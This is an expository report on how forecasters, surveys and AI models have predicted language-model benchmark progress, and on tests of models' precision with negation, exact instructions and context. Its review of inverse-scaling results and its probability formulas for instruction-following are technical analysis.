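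Forecasters can also do without a general scale and model the sequence of records on one test. In a power-law model, the error rate after the $n$th record is

$$e_n = e_1\,n^{-b}$$

where $e_1$ is the error rate after the first record and $b$ sets how quickly errors shrink. If the first record leaves 30% errors and $b$ is 0.5, the fourth leaves 15% and the sixteenth 7.5%. The predicted score never passes 100%, and results in mathematics can't distort a forecast about pronouns.

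To put dates on these records, a forecaster must also predict how often they will be broken. The intervals can be irregular, as when GPT-4 stayed at the top of the index for a year. A smooth curve gives little warning of a jump like the one on the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2019. The model works only for a test that developers still enter and that has room for new records, which excludes most of the older reading tests in the index.

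## Forecasts made by experts, forecasters and AI models

People can take account of information that a curve fitted to past scores leaves out, such as a rumour that a company is training a far bigger model, or a promising method published last week. They can also estimate the probability of outcomes that no benchmark measures, such as AI writing essays as well as a student. Since 2021 their forecasts of progress in language have mostly been too low, some of them badly so, though a few forecasters have done well.

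### Collecting and scoring judgements

The simplest approach is to survey experts. The research group AI Impacts surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability for a milestone, such as 10% by 2027, 50% by 2032 and 90% by 2050. Analysts then fit a continuous distribution to each person's answers and combine the distributions, and both steps involve judgement calls (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). In surveys about human-level AI, different framings of the same question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years, according to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.

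Tournaments give forecasters an incentive to be accurate. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned one on the forecasting platform Hypermind, with a $5,000 prize pool for each question. Many tournaments recruit superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong forecasting record. In a prediction market, people buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens, so the price can be read as a probability. Metaculus, another platform, pools its users' forecasts without trading.

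*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP, a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys monthly. Questioning the same people repeatedly shows how their views change. Some of the questions have no measurable answer, so the institute asks panellists to predict what the panel itself will say later. These predictions are easy to mistake for probabilities. The average expert expected 23% of panellists to say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The institute first presented that figure as the probability of the scenario and corrected it after a critic objected, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*. The two differ because someone could be certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and give almost no chance to a majority choosing it.

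A common way to score a probability is the Brier score, the squared distance between the stated probability $p$ and the outcome $o$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

$$B = (p-o)^2$$

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If a forecaster believes there is a 70% chance that some model will pass 90% on a reading test by December, stating 70% scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, for an expected score of 0.21. Stating 90% to sound confident gives an expected score of 0.25, so the forecaster can expect a better score from stating their actual belief.

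Ranges can be well or badly calibrated too. If a forecaster gives 90% ranges for the scores on 20 reading tests, about 18 results should fall inside them. If only 12 do, the ranges were too narrow, and anyone relying on the forecaster's next range should widen it.

### The record on MMLU

The best-documented forecasts about language models concern MMLU, the 57-subject exam. Steinhardt's forecasting contest opened in August 2021, when GPT-3's 44% was the usual comparison. The forecasters expected 57.1% by the end of June 2022, but the result was about 68%. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) places that result in the far tail of their distribution. They did even worse on MATH, a set of competition problems, where they expected 12.7% and the best model got 50.3%.

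At least two of the contest's four benchmark results fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. A well-calibrated group would do that badly only about 5% of the time if the questions were independent. The questions weren't independent, though, because a single advance in language models could raise more than one score.

Hypermind's website limited how wide a range the forecasters could enter, which is one excuse for their misses. Eli Lifland, who took part, gave a 40% chance that his own range would have included the MMLU result without that limit. The limit can't explain the miss on MATH, though. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate MATH forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record and a particular interest in AI, which could enter any distribution. In June 2022, models reached a score at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

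In July 2022 Steinhardt and a research group spent an hour forecasting the top MMLU score for the following June. Chinchilla held the record, but Google's Minerva did much better on the science and mathematics questions, so a model with the strengths of both would score 74.2%. Other likely improvements might add five points. The group also got a figure of 85% by assuming that scores would keep rising at three-quarters of their past rate. Steinhardt leaned towards a median of about 83%.

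GPT-4 scored 86.4%, at the 66th percentile of Steinhardt's forecast, so Steinhardt had given a result at least that high roughly a one-in-three chance (Steinhardt, 2023, *AI forecasting two years in*). The Metaculus crowd's forecast was nearly the same. Hypermind's median was only 72.5% when Steinhardt wrote, lower than a combination of two existing models would have scored, and the result again fell far outside Hypermind's range. Steinhardt's record that year rests on only two questions, but the reasoning also held up, since the gain came mainly from a bigger model, as predicted.

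In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and AI specialists predicted MMLU scores for 2024 and tried to persuade one another. In August 2023, Steinhardt compared their predictions with a newer Metaculus forecast for the same date. Metaculus gave a 50% chance that the score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, an outcome they had given a 5% chance, and a 30% chance that it would exceed the specialists' 95th percentile. This comparison is only as reliable as the Metaculus forecast, but that forecast drew on an extra year of evidence.

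One participant didn't answer the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's result "many months before the public". Some of the forecasters were therefore guessing a number that other people already knew, a disadvantage outsiders will probably always face.

### Dates for language milestones

In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, the median researcher expected AI to outperform people at translation by 2024 and at writing high-school essays by 2026. In 2023, the blog Planned Obsolescence judged the 2016 forecasts reasonably well calibrated overall, but said they had underestimated progress in language and overestimated it in games and robotics. It counted GPT-4 as meeting the essay milestone about three years early. The translation forecast is harder to assess because the comparison is with a fluent human and there is no agreed test.

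The forecasts in the 2022 survey were worse, even though researchers made them after the surprise on MMLU. A few months before ChatGPT's release, they still expected it to take years before AI could write an essay for a high-school history class, or answer factual questions better than an expert when the facts are easy to look up online. According to Planned Obsolescence, ChatGPT and GPT-4 did both within months. That is generous on the second milestone, because models of that period often invented facts. Dating that milestone later would make the experts' error smaller.

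In October 2023, AI Impacts put almost the same questions to 2,778 researchers (*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). Their combined forecasts gave several milestones at least a 50% chance of being reached by 2028 (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. An estimate that moves this far in a year is a weak basis for planning, though it moved in the same direction as the earlier errors.

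The NLP Community Metasurvey polled specialists in language in 2022, and only 17% agreed that bigger versions of existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important language problem this century. The respondents had guessed that 47% of their colleagues would agree. About half thought that some problems would require explicit representations of linguistic structure, such as syntax. Neither statement has a near-term date, so nobody can score them yet. But a specialist who rejected the first and accepted the second would have had little reason to expect the next year's gains, which came mostly from scaling and without built-in grammar.

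### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Most of the scored questions that forecasters have answered since then are about mathematics and programming. The results show which way forecasters tended to err, but not how large their errors would have been on questions about reading. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that experts disagree about whether recent gains in reasoning will carry over beyond those two fields at all.

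Experts on the LEAP panel gave even odds that models would reach 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, models reached 94% by September 2026. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and forecast 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts, but models passed that score before the end of 2025. Todd's forecast for a test of competitive programming was also above average, at 23% by the end of 2026, and models scored 53% a year early.

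The superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed in December 2024 were much further off on mathematics. Their median date for AI to solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054, but according to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

The AI Digest, a website that explains trends in AI, got much better results from its survey for 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median of the 421 respondents with the scores at the end of that year:

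| Benchmark | What it tests | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning research | 1.10 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competitions | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 88% | 80.9% |

These respondents were mostly followers of the AI Digest, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. A likely reason they did better than LEAP is that the survey attracted people who already expected fast progress, in a period when progress was fast. In a slow year, the same group might have been much less accurate. However, Epoch AI found that respondents who expected human-level machines after 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them sooner. Later information can't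 explain why the survey did better than LEAP, because its respondents gave their 40% for FrontierMath around the start of 2025, months before Todd gave 32% for a date a year further off.

For 2026 the AI Digest added a question about the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score. Manifold has a play-money market on the same question, *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* In April its traders gave a 28% chance to a score between 170 and 175 and 26% to one between 175 and 180, which puts their median at about 174. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November. The market will be settled using the scores Epoch AI shows at the end of December. Because the bands are only five points wide, a recalculation by Epoch could decide who wins.

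No survey question of this kind was about a reading test, and the index itself contains few recent reading tests. Anyone forecasting how precisely models will follow a contract in 2028 has little evidence beyond the general direction of past errors.

### Why so many forecasts were too low

Todd attributes part of the error to extrapolating in a straight line. Near the bottom of a logistic curve, steady progress multiplies the score, so a rise from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who expects a score of 10% to rise by only another two points, to 12%, will guess far too low. This fits the results on FrontierMath, where the best score was 2% at the time of the AI Digest's survey and a new OpenAI model then raised it to 24%. Todd's forecasts improved after he corrected for straight-line extrapolation.

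This explanation fits MMLU much less well. Guessing gives 25% on that exam, so the 2021 starting score of 44% was already about a quarter of the way from chance to a perfect score, where a logistic curve is fairly steep. If a straight line from 44% reaches 57% after a year, a logistic curve with the same initial slope and a ceiling of 100% reaches between 59% and 60%. The actual result was 68%, so thinking in straight lines accounts for two or three of the 11 points by which the forecast fell short.

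Another suggestion is that forecasters didn't expect companies to spend so much. In the 2022 tournament, both the superforecasters and the specialists predicted that the most expensive training run of 2030 would cost roughly $100 million to $180 million. Planned Obsolescence called this a massive underestimate and expected a run to pass $1 billion by 2025. Such an error would badly distort any forecast for 2030, but it can't explain why forecasters didn't anticipate Chinchilla's 68% on MMLU in 2022. Chinchilla took only about twice as much compute as GPT-3, so knowing every company's budget in advance would have given forecasters little reason to expect that score.

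The forecasters of 2021 did not have the method used for Chinchilla, a smaller model trained on much more text. The jump on MATH also came from new methods, including extra training on mathematical text and getting the model to write out its reasoning. The gain on MMLU between 2022 and 2023 came mainly from scale. Steinhardt had expected this, and his forecast was close. The largest forecasting error on language therefore came in the year when methods changed, as one would expect, but two years of one benchmark are a very small sample.

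Forecasters can also be slow to trust a new method after it appears. Todd recalls being unsure in early 2025 whether the faster trend that came with reasoning models would last, and often forecasting halfway between that trend and the old one. This was reasonable given the evidence at the time, but the forecasts were too low.

Some forecasters hadn't kept up with recent results. In the first round of the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the MATH benchmark in 2024 was 55%, but Minerva reached 50% at about the time those forecasts were due. The superforecasters may have run out of time, and they later raised their forecasts, but the episode suggests that checking the current record is more useful than any theory of progress.

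### When forecasters expected too much

Forecasters don't always underestimate AI progress. An early analysis of Metaculus's AI questions found weak evidence that the crowd had expected more progress than occurred. Steinhardt's 2021 contest included a test of whether image classifiers still work on pictures slightly altered to fool them. The forecasters expected 70.4% accuracy by June 2022, and the best system fell somewhat short. Steinhardt contrasts this slow progress on robustness with the fast progress on capabilities. Precision in reading somewhat resembles robustness, since changing a single word can reverse the right answer, but one test of image classifiers is weak evidence about text.

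Respondents to the AI Digest's survey predicted too high a score on SWE-bench Verified. Several had argued that scores rise quickly on the steep part of an S-curve and so would soon be close to the ceiling of about 90%. Epoch AI found their arguments reasonable and couldn't say why the score had stopped at 80.9%. By mid-2026 the record was 97%, so the respondents were right about where the score was heading but several months too early. Forecasters who know about logistic curves can still be wrong, because they have to judge when the steep part will end and where the ceiling is.

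The leaders of AI companies have also been slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that people would have forecast fairly well by expecting what these leaders promised in six months to take six to 18 months. AI progress has been 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress that many readers had considered far-fetched.

The AI Digest's respondents forecast benchmark scores fairly well but misjudged AI's effects, overestimating public concern and underestimating sales. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and the figure was about 0.6%. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion.

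### AI models as forecasters

AI models have become good at answering general forecasting questions about world events. In mid-2026, *AI forecasting in 2026* found them better than the public but worse than the best human forecasters, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* predicted that they would match the best in about six months.

Predicting research advances seems to be harder for AI models. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CUSP, a test built from 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026, about a quarter of them in AI. Among other tasks, six models had to predict whether a described advance would happen by a given date, and they did about as well as a coin toss. GPT-5.4 picked the technical approach that worked from four options 79% of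 the time, but was no better than the other models at predicting whether the advance would happen.

When the models had to name a date, they tended to predict one that was too late, with median errors ranging from four months to more than two years. Part of this error, which resembles the human tendency to underestimate progress, comes from the design of the test. CUSP includes only advances that had happened by March 2026, which leaves out those that took longer than expected or never came. Even an unbiased forecaster would therefore look too pessimistic on this set.

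Wu and colleagues also compared people with GPT-4o on 100 advances in AI, giving both the same background material. People were right 73% of the time about whether an advance would happen, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o. The participants answered after the events and had to skip any they recognised, but hindsight may still have influenced some answers. GPT-4o is also an old model, with training data that end in October 2023.

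CUSP includes forecasts that six AI models made in April 2026 of benchmark scores that were not yet known. On MMMLU, a multilingual version of MMLU, the best score was then 92.6%, and the models predicted between 93.3% and 94.2% for October 2026 and between 94% and 95.8% a year later. With so little room left below 100%, almost any sensible guess will be close, so a close forecast will be weak evidence of forecasting skill. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test of expert knowledge, the models predicted scores of 62% to 74% without tools for October 2027, up from a record of 56.8%.

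Some of these forecasts are inconsistent. DeepSeek R1 predicted a record of 64% on Humanity's Last Exam for April 2027 and 62% for October 2027, although a record can't fall. GPT-OSS made the same mistake on MMMLU. The models presumably answered each date as a separate question. Wu and colleagues did not score these predictions, but they report how one forecast on another benchmark turned out. The record on a test of computer use was 79.6% in April and reached 83% in May, earlier than any of the six models had predicted.

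Models do better when they forecast something narrower. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, gave 11 language models the first 20% of a training run, together with its settings and excerpts of its code, and asked them to predict the rest. The study covers 682 real runs. Its skill score compares a forecast with the simplest alternative, which is to assume that nothing will change after the last observed value:

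$$S = 1 - \frac{\text{error of the forecast}}{\text{error of assuming no change}}$$

The ratio is a geometric average over many runs. A score of 0 means a forecast is no better than assuming no change, and 1 means it is perfect. On training loss, the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.66, so its errors were about a third as large as those of the no-change forecast. The best curve-fitting program, which only extrapolates, scored 0.62, so the language model's knowledge of the experiment added little on smooth curves. On the noisier reward curves of reinforcement learning, the best language model scored 0.43, compared with 0.13 for the best curve-fitting program.

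Zhao and colleagues also tried the method on AI agents that carry out research tasks, but for a single agent's progress the forecasts were no better than repeating the last value. None of the methods could reliably predict which training runs would fail. On loss curves, adding data from related runs helped most, cutting the error by 39%. An outsider forecasting next year's leading models has neither related runs nor the first fifth of the curve, and would still have to convert the predicted loss into a reading score.

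## Precision in reading and following exact wording

The surveys and the capability index contain little about exact reading, so a forecast of precision has to start from specialised tests, which are mostly small and rarely repeated.

### How researchers test precision

Most of these tests change a few words and check whether the model's answer changes when it should. In a minimal pair, two questions differ in one element, such as the word "not". A contrast set has several altered versions of the same item. Rewording tests keep the meaning, so the answer should stay the same. Other tests give instructions with conditions that a short program can check.

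| Kind of test | Example | What a precise model does |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal pair | "What is the capital of Spain?" / "What is not the capital of Spain?" | Answers Madrid, then anything but Madrid |
| Contrast set | "At least three tenants have paid" / "At most three tenants have paid". Could five have paid? | Answers yes, then no |
| Rewording | "Is Barq's root beer a Pepsi product?" / "Does Pepsi make Barq's root beer?" | Answers no both times |
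| Checkable instruction | "Maintain a 2:1 ratio of declarative to interrogative sentences" | Writes two statements for every question |

Rewordings alone can't establish precision. A model that skipped every "not" could still be perfectly consistent across them.

The best-known test of checkable instructions is IFEval, from 2023. According to *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025), it has 541 prompts and 25 types of condition, such as word counts and required keywords. Researchers often report both the share of individual conditions that a model meets and the share of prompts on which it meets all of them, as *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) does.

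By mid-2025 many leading models scored above 80% on IFEval, as did some with only 2 billion weights. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) suspected that developers had tuned their models to IFEval's 25 types of instruction. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, they introduced a successor, IFBench, with 58 new types and 300 prompts. GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet both scored below 50% on it in July 2025.

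The new conditions are also harder, so the drop doesn't prove much about tuning. One of their training experiments is stronger evidence. They used reinforcement learning to train models to obey conditions such as a maximum number of sentences. A model trained only on limits between 20 and 40 scored lower on limits up to 20 than models whose training had covered that range. A person who understands "at most 30 sentences" also understands "at most ten", so the model had learned something narrower than the meaning of the words.

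### Two negation tests from autumn 2026

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim et al., October 2026) tested models on questions like the one about Spain. The researchers built about 105,000 pairs by adding "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" to questions from six benchmarks. When a model had answered the original question correctly, Claude Sonnet 5 changed its answer to the negated version 60.3% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 48.0%. In the remaining cases, the models repeated an answer that the negated question had ruled out. Stronger models from both companies were already available, so these figures aren't the limit of what AI could do that month.

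The questions are also odd. Someone who asks a chatbot "What is not the capital of Spain?" may well have made a typing error, and the model may answer as if they had. Yoon and colleagues filtered out ungrammatical and ambiguous questions but deliberately kept unnatural ones. Still, typing errors can't explain all the results. Models tend to give the same answer to negated questions of a given kind, such as Paris for capitals, and they failed especially often when that was the answer they had to avoid.

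A month earlier, Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026), in *Not What You Meant*, had tested whether models can apply a stated meaning of "not". Suppose the rules are that Anna is on duty if Ben is not, and Ben is on duty if Anna is not. Is Anna on duty? The rules allow two situations, one with Anna on duty and one with Ben. The answer is yes if a claim counts as true when it holds in at least one situation, and no if it has to hold in all of them. Under a third reading, the answer is undetermined. Bao and colleagues generated 120 larger puzzles of this type, told the models which reading to use, and checked the answers with logic programs.

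Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol got every answer right under all four readings in the test. With no mistakes on 120 puzzles, the true error rate could still be as high as 2.5%, and all the puzzles were of similar size. Three open models did much worse. The best scored between 59% and 74% depending on the reading, and all three were sensitive to rule order on more than half of the reshuffled puzzles, although the order did not affect the logic.

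Claude Sonnet 5 was perfect on one negation test and wrong two times in five on another. This is probably because Bao and colleagues' prompts drew attention to the negation and encouraged step-by-step work, while a short factual question does neither. A forecast of how well models handle negation therefore has to specify the kind of text.

### Why small gains per condition matter

A model that meets each condition with probability $p$, independently of the others, meets all $n$ conditions of an instruction with probability

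$$P(\text{all } n) = p^n$$

Raising $p$ from 0.95 to 0.99 increases the earlier figure of 60% for ten conditions to 90%, so a gain of four points per condition becomes thirty points per instruction. These figures assume that lapses are independent. The success rate per instruction is lowest when lapses never occur together, because each one then spoils a different instruction. If they always occur together, a few instructions go completely wrong and the rest are followed perfectly.

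| Success per condition | All ten, lapses never coincide | All ten, independent | All ten, lapses always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0% | 35% | 90% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 60% | 95% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 90% | 99% |

If lapses cluster strongly, the score starts high and has little room to improve. Whether the data suggest strong clustering depends on the kind of repetition.

When an instruction contains several conditions, treating a model's success on each as independent seems to be a fair approximation. While preparing training data, Pyatkin and colleagues had five open models respond to prompts with up to five conditions each. Of the responses that met every condition, 54% were to prompts with one condition and only 2% to prompts with five. If the prompts were spread evenly from one condition to five and a model met each condition 44% of the time, independently, those shares would be 57%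 and 2%, and about 15% of all responses would meet every condition. The five models averaged 16%. The fit is close, although the even spread is an assumption and these were older models facing hard conditions.

A model's failures are far from independent when it faces the same request in slightly different words. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compares ordinary accuracy with a stricter score that requires success on all ten closely related versions of an instruction. On word-count conditions, GPT-5 had an ordinary accuracy of 96.0% and a stricter score of 88.0%, where independence would have given 66%. Qwen3-32B, an open model, fell from 83.1% to 40.0%, where independence would have given 16%. The failures were concentrated in certain requests, presumably the hard ones, which stay hard in most of their versions.

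The formula is therefore reasonable for a long list of different conditions, but it underestimates how well a model does when it repeats one kind of check. In that case the number to forecast is the share of requests on which the model is unreliable, which an average per condition doesn't show.

### The negation case from the Inverse Scaling Prize

A forecast for $p$ usually assumes that larger models will do better. In 2022 a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, offered money for tasks on which they do worse. It drew 99 submissions, and the organisers gave prizes to 11 of them. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, describe the winners, including a test of negation called NeQA. Its creators took multiple-choice questions with "is" in them and added "not", which reverses the right answer:

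> A beagle is not a type of _____?
> A. dog
> B. pigeon

The answer is B. Human reviewers agreed with the answer key on 98% of the items they checked. Small models scored about 50%, no better than guessing. Beyond roughly $10^{22}$ FLOP of training compute, several families of models, including GPT-3, fell below chance because they had learned that a beagle is a dog and so chose "dog".

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, then ran the contest's tasks on PaLM, whose largest version used about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. Six of the 11 tasks turned out to be U-shaped, meaning that scores fell and then rose again with size. NeQA was one of them:

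| NeQA accuracy by number of weights | 1 billion | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 43.7% | 46.3% | 29.0% | 40.0% |
| With one worked example that shows its reasoning | 53.7% | 52.7% | 69.3% | 89.0% |

When the prompt contained only the question, the recovery was partial, since 40% is still worse than guessing. When the prompt also included a worked example, the largest model did well and the decline disappeared. The reversal therefore came from both model size and a better prompt.

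Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Positive Scaling*, explain the curve by splitting the task in two. A model has to know the answer to the original question, and it has to notice the "not". With two options, the idea comes down to a short formula:

$$s = nq + (1-n)(1-q)$$

Here $s$ is the score on negated questions, $q$ is the probability that the model would answer the original question correctly, and $n$ is the probability that it takes the "not" into account. If it ignores the "not", it can only be right by being wrong about the original question. Four imaginary models of increasing size show the effect:

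| Knows the original answer ($q$) | Notices "not" ($n$) | Score on negated questions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 75% | 5% | 28% |
| 90% | 40% | 42% |
| 95% | 95% | 91% |

Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues found that knowledge grew steadily with model size, while sensitivity to negation stayed low and then climbed steeply. As a result, the score falls before it rises, even though both abilities improve at every step. Sensitivity to negation began to climb at smaller sizes in models with more post-training, or when the prompt gave more help.

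This makes extrapolating from a short series unreliable. *Emergent inabilities?* (2023) notes that NeQA scores looked stable or even rising up to about 7 billion weights. A forecaster who had only those models would have predicted no change or slow progress, while one who had the contest's larger models would have predicted further decline. Both would have been wrong about the direction of scores for the models that came next.

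A single data point can change the shape of such a curve. In an early version of their paper, Wei, Kim and colleagues accidentally swapped the 62-billion-weight PaLM model's results on NeQA and another task. Swapping those two figures in the final table gives a NeQA series of 43.7, 46.3, 44.8, 40.0, which looks like a slow decline with no recovery.

Measuring the two abilities separately would give more warning. Yoon and colleagues' rate of changed answers is close to a direct measure of $n$. For the three sizes of Google's open Gemma 3 models, it rose from 39% to 47% to 63%, so on average size helped. But dips of this kind still occur: on one of the six sources of questions, a set about invented family trees and friendships, the rate fell from 66% to 50%, then rose to 70%.

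Performance on some of the contest's tasks did not recover when expected. In one, the model must complete a quotation that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" so that it ends in the word "heavy". GPT-4 scored below chance on this task and below every size of GPT-3, because it tended to complete the familiar proverb instead. *Probing Quantifier Comprehension in Large Language Models* (2023) also reports declining performance on quantifiers, the words that express how many.

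### Does precision come with general ability?

If precision tracks general capability, forecasters could predict it from a capability index and wouldn't need a separate series. The best evidence that it does comes from Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*. They gave nine open models 100 questions from each of six benchmarks. Each question had 24 versions, which differed in phrasing, number of examples, stray characters and the randomness of the model's output. A model counted as consistent on a question only if it gave the same answer to all 24.

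Accuracy accounted for 92.4% of the variation in consistency. The models classified film reviews with 95% to 97% accuracy and were consistent on 81% to 94% of them. If their errors had been independent, they would have been consistent on 33% to 54%. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that once models master a task, they handle it reliably however a user presents it.

The correlation is impressive, but it mixes very easy tasks with very hard ones, which is bound to produce a strong trend. Within a task, models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in consistency. Two versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss had nearly equal accuracy on BoolQ, but the larger was consistent on 78% of questions and the smaller on only 56%. The study also varied only things that shouldn't affect the answer, so it doesn't show that a model good at film reviews will notice when a "not" reverses one.

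The contrary view is older. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) found that newer models declined fewer questions and more often gave plausible wrong answers instead. It also found that models had become more consistent when questions were reworded, which agrees with Ashury-Tahan and colleagues.

Several 2026 studies of open models report similar declines. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models with questions about concepts that don't exist. Qwen 3 models generally got better at declining to answer as their size increased to 14 billion weights, but the 32-billion version invented answers much more often. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) finds that larger models begin a response with better knowledge but lose accuracy faster as they continue. Its analysis of error shares covers models with 1.7 billion to 14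 billion weights, and the NeQA results are a reason not to extend such a trend to models many times larger.

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 benchmark problems on which small models averaged 66.1% and large ones 41.5%. The study selected these problems because large models did worse on them, which makes the gap less surprising. They made up 11.3% of the BoolQ problems and smaller shares of the other benchmarks. A search through many problems will always turn up some like these by chance.

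There is also a theoretical argument that reliability has a limit. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, defines a ceiling for each task:

$$R^* = 1 - \frac{H(Y \mid X)}{H(Y)}$$

$H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the right output $Y$ before anyone sees the prompt $X$, and $H(Y \mid X)$ is what remains afterwards. If yes and no are equally common answers and one question in five leaves the matter completely open, no model, however large, can remove more than 0.8 of the uncertainty. If the prompt fully determines the answer, as in arithmetic and most precision tests, the ceiling is 1. Even when a text leaves something open, as "Not all of the tenants have paid" does, a precise reader can say so and be right. The theory therefore gives little reason to expect progress in precision to stop early.

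Training experiments are better evidence on whether precision is a separate ability. Yoon and colleagues trained a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on negated questions from one benchmark. The rate at which it changed its answers rose from 58% to 97% on that benchmark's test questions and from 47% to 85% on the five other sources. Its average on four general benchmarks fell only slightly, from 78.0 to 77.7. Precision about negation can therefore improve a lot while general ability stays about the same.

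Training a model to follow exact wording can also make it less helpful in general. Pyatkin and colleagues' training raised an 8-billion-weight model from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench, but lowered its score on a test of general helpfulness from 33.5 to 21.3. For example, one prompt posed a problem about a flower shop's profits and required certain words, at least 972 words in total and some highlighting. The output repeated the required words in bold, over and over, and never mentioned flowers.

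General ability probably helps with precision, especially with consistency across rewordings. But precision also depends on how much developers train for it, which a capability index doesn't measure.

### What the trends imply

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues expect consistency to improve without special effort as models master more tasks, and they suggest that researchers could spend less time measuring it. Pyatkin and colleagues see a larger role for training, and found that practice on a wider variety of conditions helped models handle unfamiliar ones. Neither group gives dates or probabilities.

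The capability index implied that errors on ambiguous pronouns fall by roughly 40% a year. If the share of conditions a model misses fell at the same rate, a model that meets 95% of conditions now would meet about 97% in a year and 99% in three years. For instructions with ten independent conditions, the share it follows completely would rise from 60% now to 74% in a year and 90% in three years. This is only an illustration, because nobody has shown that instruction-following improves as fast as pronoun resolution.

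IFEval has the longest usable record, including the capability boundary that Zhang and colleagues fitted. But so many models score above 80% that further gains would be weak evidence of how well models perform under unfamiliar conditions. IFBench is a better test of that, but Pyatkin and colleagues' results cover only one point in time, July 2025.

Negation has several good tests, but NeQA, the duty-roster puzzles and the questions about capitals differ too much for their results to form a single trend over time. Even the form of the negation can affect accuracy. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports very different accuracy depending on whether the same negation appears as a prefix, like "un-", or as the word "not". Yoon and colleagues plan to release their pairs, and running them unchanged on each new generation of models would produce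 the first record long enough to extrapolate.

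## Meaning that depends on the conversation and on what is left unsaid

The negation tests change one word and leave its surroundings alone. Tests of context-sensitivity more often ask what the surroundings add to the words. Apart from ambiguous pronouns and words with several senses, which the Winograd-style and Word-in-Context tests cover, researchers have concentrated on four phenomena:

| Phenomenon | Example | What the reader has to work out |
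|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | "The board discussed the strike at the factory." | Whether the board met at the factory or the strike took place there |
| Reference to earlier turns | "Use the first draft, but with the ending of the other one." | Which two drafts the writer means, perhaps from many messages back |
| Implicature | "Is the report any good?" "The font is nice." | That the speaker thinks the report is bad |
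| Cancellation | "The font is nice. So is everything else about it." | That the speaker has withdrawn the criticism |

### One exchange, three readings

Suppose someone asks "How was Alex's performance?" and a friend replies "Alex sang a song." The reply literally means only that Alex sang, but most listeners will also conclude that the performance was poor. The philosopher Paul Grice explained such inferences in 1975 by assuming that speakers cooperate, which includes giving as much relevant information as the listener needs. The person asking wanted an opinion, and a friend who had enjoyed the performance would have given one. The friend most likely withheld their opinion because it was unkind.

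Now suppose the friend adds, "It was the best thing I've heard all year." The listener drops the idea that the performance was poor but still believes that Alex sang a song. Linguists use this difference to separate an implicature from literal meaning. A speaker can cancel an implicature without self-contradiction, whereas "Alex sang a song, but Alex didn't sing" is contradictory.

One line of research, known as the Rational Speech Acts framework, treats the listener's inference as a calculation of probabilities:

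$$P(\text{poor}\mid\text{reply})=\frac{P(\text{reply}\mid\text{poor})\,P(\text{poor})}{P(\text{reply}\mid\text{poor})\,P(\text{poor})+P(\text{reply}\mid\text{good})\,P(\text{good})}$$

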